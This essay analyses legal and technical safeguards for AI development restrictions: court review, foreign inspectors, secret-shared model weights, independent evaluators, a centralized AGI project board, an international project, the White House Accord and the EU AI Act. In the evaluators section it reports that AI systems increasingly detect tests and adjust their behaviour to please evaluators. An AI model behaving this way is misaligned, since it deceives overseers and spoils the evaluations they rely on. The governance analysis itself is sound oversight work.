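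Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks slowing AI development is simpler than most people assume. In an interview, he says that fewer than 10 people, mainly heads of AI companies and leaders of a few countries, could do it if they agreed. Such a deal would need hardly any policing at first. But no legislature or court would back it, so the same few people could change or drop it at any time.

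### Scope, end dates and courts

A legislature can write the usual safeguards for limiting an agency into a restriction, starting with a narrow scope. The law could cover only training runs above a set size and forbid the agency to use its records for any other purpose. This would make it illegal to use a chip register to cut off a newspaper's computers or a list of researchers to find the government's critics.

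Officials can evade a narrow scope by interpreting its wording broadly, as the American government did to collect phone records after 2001. A compute threshold is especially easy to exploit because it has to fall as algorithms improve, so somebody needs the power to lower it. The agency could propose each reduction and leave the decision to the legislature. The law could also require the agency to publish its legal interpretations. A government with a firm majority could still widen the scope, but it would have to do so in public.

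An end date stops a restriction from continuing merely because nobody repeals it. A government can remove this protection by renewing the law, or by letting it lapse and passing a new one, as many governments did with their pandemic emergencies. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. Its parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60% of the members. If an AI law copied this rule, just over 40% of legislators could end a restriction while the danger remained, and companies that wanted to resume training could lobby that minority.

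Court review mainly blocks arbitrary decisions, such as refusing a licence to a company that has criticised the president. It works only if judges may examine the government's reasons. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the appeals court asked little more than whether the defence secretary's judgement was reasonable. An AI law could instead require judges to decide for themselves whether a restriction is justified. In an emergency, an agency's order could take effect at once but lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court confirmed it.

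A determined government could keep evidence secret, appoint friendly judges or ignore a ruling. Ignoring a ruling is at least easy to notice, and a government that does so loses support while elections still count. But that deterrent could weaken during a long restriction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even Daniel Kokotajlo's proposed slowdown would leave only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. A government that no longer needed most people's work or taxes would have less to fear from their anger. Laws that depend on voters therefore protect people most in the early years of a restriction.

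### Rival inspectors and private data

Inspectors from a rival country are the best protection against a government that secretly exempts itself from a restriction. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have a strong reason to report a hidden military project, and an American president could not fire them for it. The president could expel them, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, but the expulsion would alert everyone else.

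Foreign inspectors do much less to protect citizens from their own governments. China would gain nothing by objecting if American officials harassed an American researcher, and the United States might overlook the same thing in China to preserve the treaty. Two governments that found the controls useful at home could also agree to ignore each other's abuses.

Citizens therefore also need domestic safeguards, which are much weaker in some countries than in others. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a system of checks and balances among people, the state, companies and AI systems. The proposal covers only liberal democracies with market economies, because it depends on institutions that can divide power. China, which would be one of the two main parties to any serious AI treaty, is outside that group.

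In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo goes further than inspection and asks for "total research transparency" between AI projects as part of a deal between the United States and China. A project that published all its research would struggle to hide a loyalty to one leader. But publication would also give its methods to anyone who wanted to break the deal, a danger that Christiano wants better security to prevent. This openness is much safer once inspectors can already detect large training runs.

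Inspection also creates records, which a government could use to watch its own people. Verification that reveals no private data would reduce this danger. With Shavit's fingerprint checks, inspectors would need to learn only whether a chip's work matched the developer's record. An official who wanted to know what a newspaper or political party was doing with its chips would learn nothing useful from the checks.

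The easiest way to defeat this safeguard would be to change the software on the chips so that they reported more. Chips could reject any update not signed by several independent parties. A government could still order companies to hand over the data another way, but it would need each company's cooperation, and some might object publicly. Because the agency never holds the data, a later government would inherit no data from it to misuse.

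### Dividing control of chips and models

If several parties had to act together, no one could use the off switch or the model alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests splitting an encrypted model among the countries that founded the project. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the key. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key.

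Curves that take more points to determine allow stricter rules. With nine founding countries, the rule might be that any six together could recover the key. No single president could then steal the model, and any four countries could prevent its use by refusing to take part.

But this protects only a stored model. To run the model, somebody has to reassemble it on working chips, and whoever controls the building can then take it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. An American government willing to break the treaty could wait until the model was running there and send in soldiers to seize it.

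The proposal also gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that disable the data centres. If one country could use them alone, it could stop a coup, but it could also threaten to shut everything down to get its way. If several countries had to agree, they might act too late. Forethought notes that the United States would plausibly not accept such switches. A milder version would let each country own some of the chips and destroy only its own, leaving the rest running.

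### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can discover hidden loyalties, concealed test results and secret arrangements between a company and a president. They need to see the training data and how the company uses its own models, because tests alone would miss a good deal. AI systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want.

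A company can weaken this safeguard without expelling anyone, as Anthropic did when it removed most of METR's best evidence. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* described the evaluators at OpenAI as only "somewhat embedded". A government could do more damage by requiring security clearances and then withdrawing them from evaluators who caused trouble, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer.

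A law could let evaluators report to the legislature without permission from the company or the executive branch, and bar the company from choosing or dismissing them. Some details would have to stay secret, since a full public report might help other developers copy a dangerous method. But a committee drawn from both parties could receive the complete report, so a president who wanted to hide something would have to silence many more people.

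### Safeguards inside a government project

A government that ran a single project would also need safeguards against abuse by its own officials. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the American government has taken control of AGI development and proposes ways to make the result less dangerous. She takes no position on whether centralising is wise. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

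The central safeguard is a board of technical experts whose decisions Congress would make binding. The project could not train a new model or expand an AI system's permissions without the board's approval. At fixed checkpoints, the burden would be on staff to make the case that going further was safe. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

To get bad news to those in charge, technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model's effective computing power (which includes gains from better algorithms) grew by a set amount, and whenever the model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework required tests each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A 64-fold increase would therefore have triggered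 six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by using a separate channel, where a representative would argue for them. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. This addresses the problem that made China's famine so deadly, which was that officials had good reason to hide bad news.

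Most of these measures protect people from accidents better than from rulers. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's audit and risk teams. They would not go to Congress or the courts, so a president who wanted to misuse the project would hear of a useful new ability before anyone who might object. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a division of the project to prepare for internal power grabs, but that division would be part of the organisation that someone was trying to seize. Sending the same reports to congressional leaders of both parties would help.

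The board's independence would also depend on who could dismiss its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies that were meant to be independent while they challenged their dismissals in court. A president who could do the same to an AI board could replace its members with people who approved everything. Congress could pass a law making dismissal harder, but the courts might not uphold it.

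A president might create the project without Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the executive control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, it might let a president buy up or redirect so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, the country would get the most dangerous kind of restriction with none of the safeguards. Congress could prevent this by requiring its consent for any single project, which would be easier to do before one existed.

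Even a well-designed board would be a single check, in place of the many that several rival developers now provide. A national project is therefore very hard to justify for anyone whose break-even figure is 25%.

### An international project with an American majority

Sharing a single project among countries could restore some of the missing rivalry. Forethought proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

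The monopoly is meant to give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, and having several founding countries is meant to stop any one of them from becoming a dictator. Each would fear being dominated by the rest, so it would insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, and a majority of them are much less likely to want this than a single leader is. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.1%.

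The voting rules undo much of this protection. Votes would be allocated by investment, and the United States would hold 52%, so it could make ordinary decisions without the other eight leaders. The risk that one ambitious leader controlled those decisions would return to 10%. Major decisions, such as choosing the developer, releasing a model or setting the values it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other founders would have 15% between them, 10% would be set aside for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%.

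If only the shares already issued counted, the United States would begin with 52 of 77, or about 68%, and could also make major decisions alone. The summary of the proposal prevents this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding countries, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The condition is the most important safeguard in the plan and should be in the treaty. Either way, the other countries could never reach two-thirds of the shares without the United States, so they could not vote to enforce the rules against it.

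An end date comes too late to solve the problem. The founding arrangement would last until five years after the project built AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat is a precedent that gives some hope, because it began in 1964 with an American majority and from 1973 let no member cast more than 40% of the votes. But satellites did not let the United States overpower the other members. A government that had controlled AGI for five years might have no reason to give up its majority, and the others might be unable to force it to. The American share should fall before the project builds AGI, for instance when it passes a set level of capability.

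These faults are easier to find because the draft is specific, and Forethought presents it as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details. The author thinks an international project is the best feasible option but is not confident, and has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because they are more hopeful that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. As in the table, a lower risk of takeover leaves less reason to accept a monopoly.

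### The White House Accord and the EU's powers

The United States has chosen an arrangement with almost no legal powers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

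An accord without legal force cannot be used to shut down a newspaper's computers or imprison a researcher. It also cannot stop a company from taking a dangerous risk, so it would do little to lower the first figure in the calculation. The second figure may not stay low either, because a president can still reward companies that cooperate and make life difficult for others. If he does so informally, a judge may have no order to review. The choice of Clayton adds to this concern, because the intelligence agencies he oversees would be among the main users of AI for surveillance. An overseer who answered to Congress would be a better check on those agencies.

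From August 2026 the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models and appoint independent experts to help. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

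The Act does fairly well on scope and court review. The Commission's powers over these models apply to their developers, so it has no reason to police ordinary users. Companies can challenge its decisions before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change a fine. The Commission has no army or police force, and its members depend on 27 governments, which would object if one government tried to take control of the Commission. A determined group could still weaken the law by amending it, but only with support from most of those governments and from the European Parliament.

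The Act gives much less protection against a state exempting itself. It does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European government could build a system for its army or intelligence service that no Commission official would inspect. The Act also regulates only models that developers put on the European market, so it does not stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home and keeping it there. These gaps matter less while the law mainly requires tests and reports. If the EU turned it into a ban, the military exemption would make national governments the only lawful owners of the banned systems.
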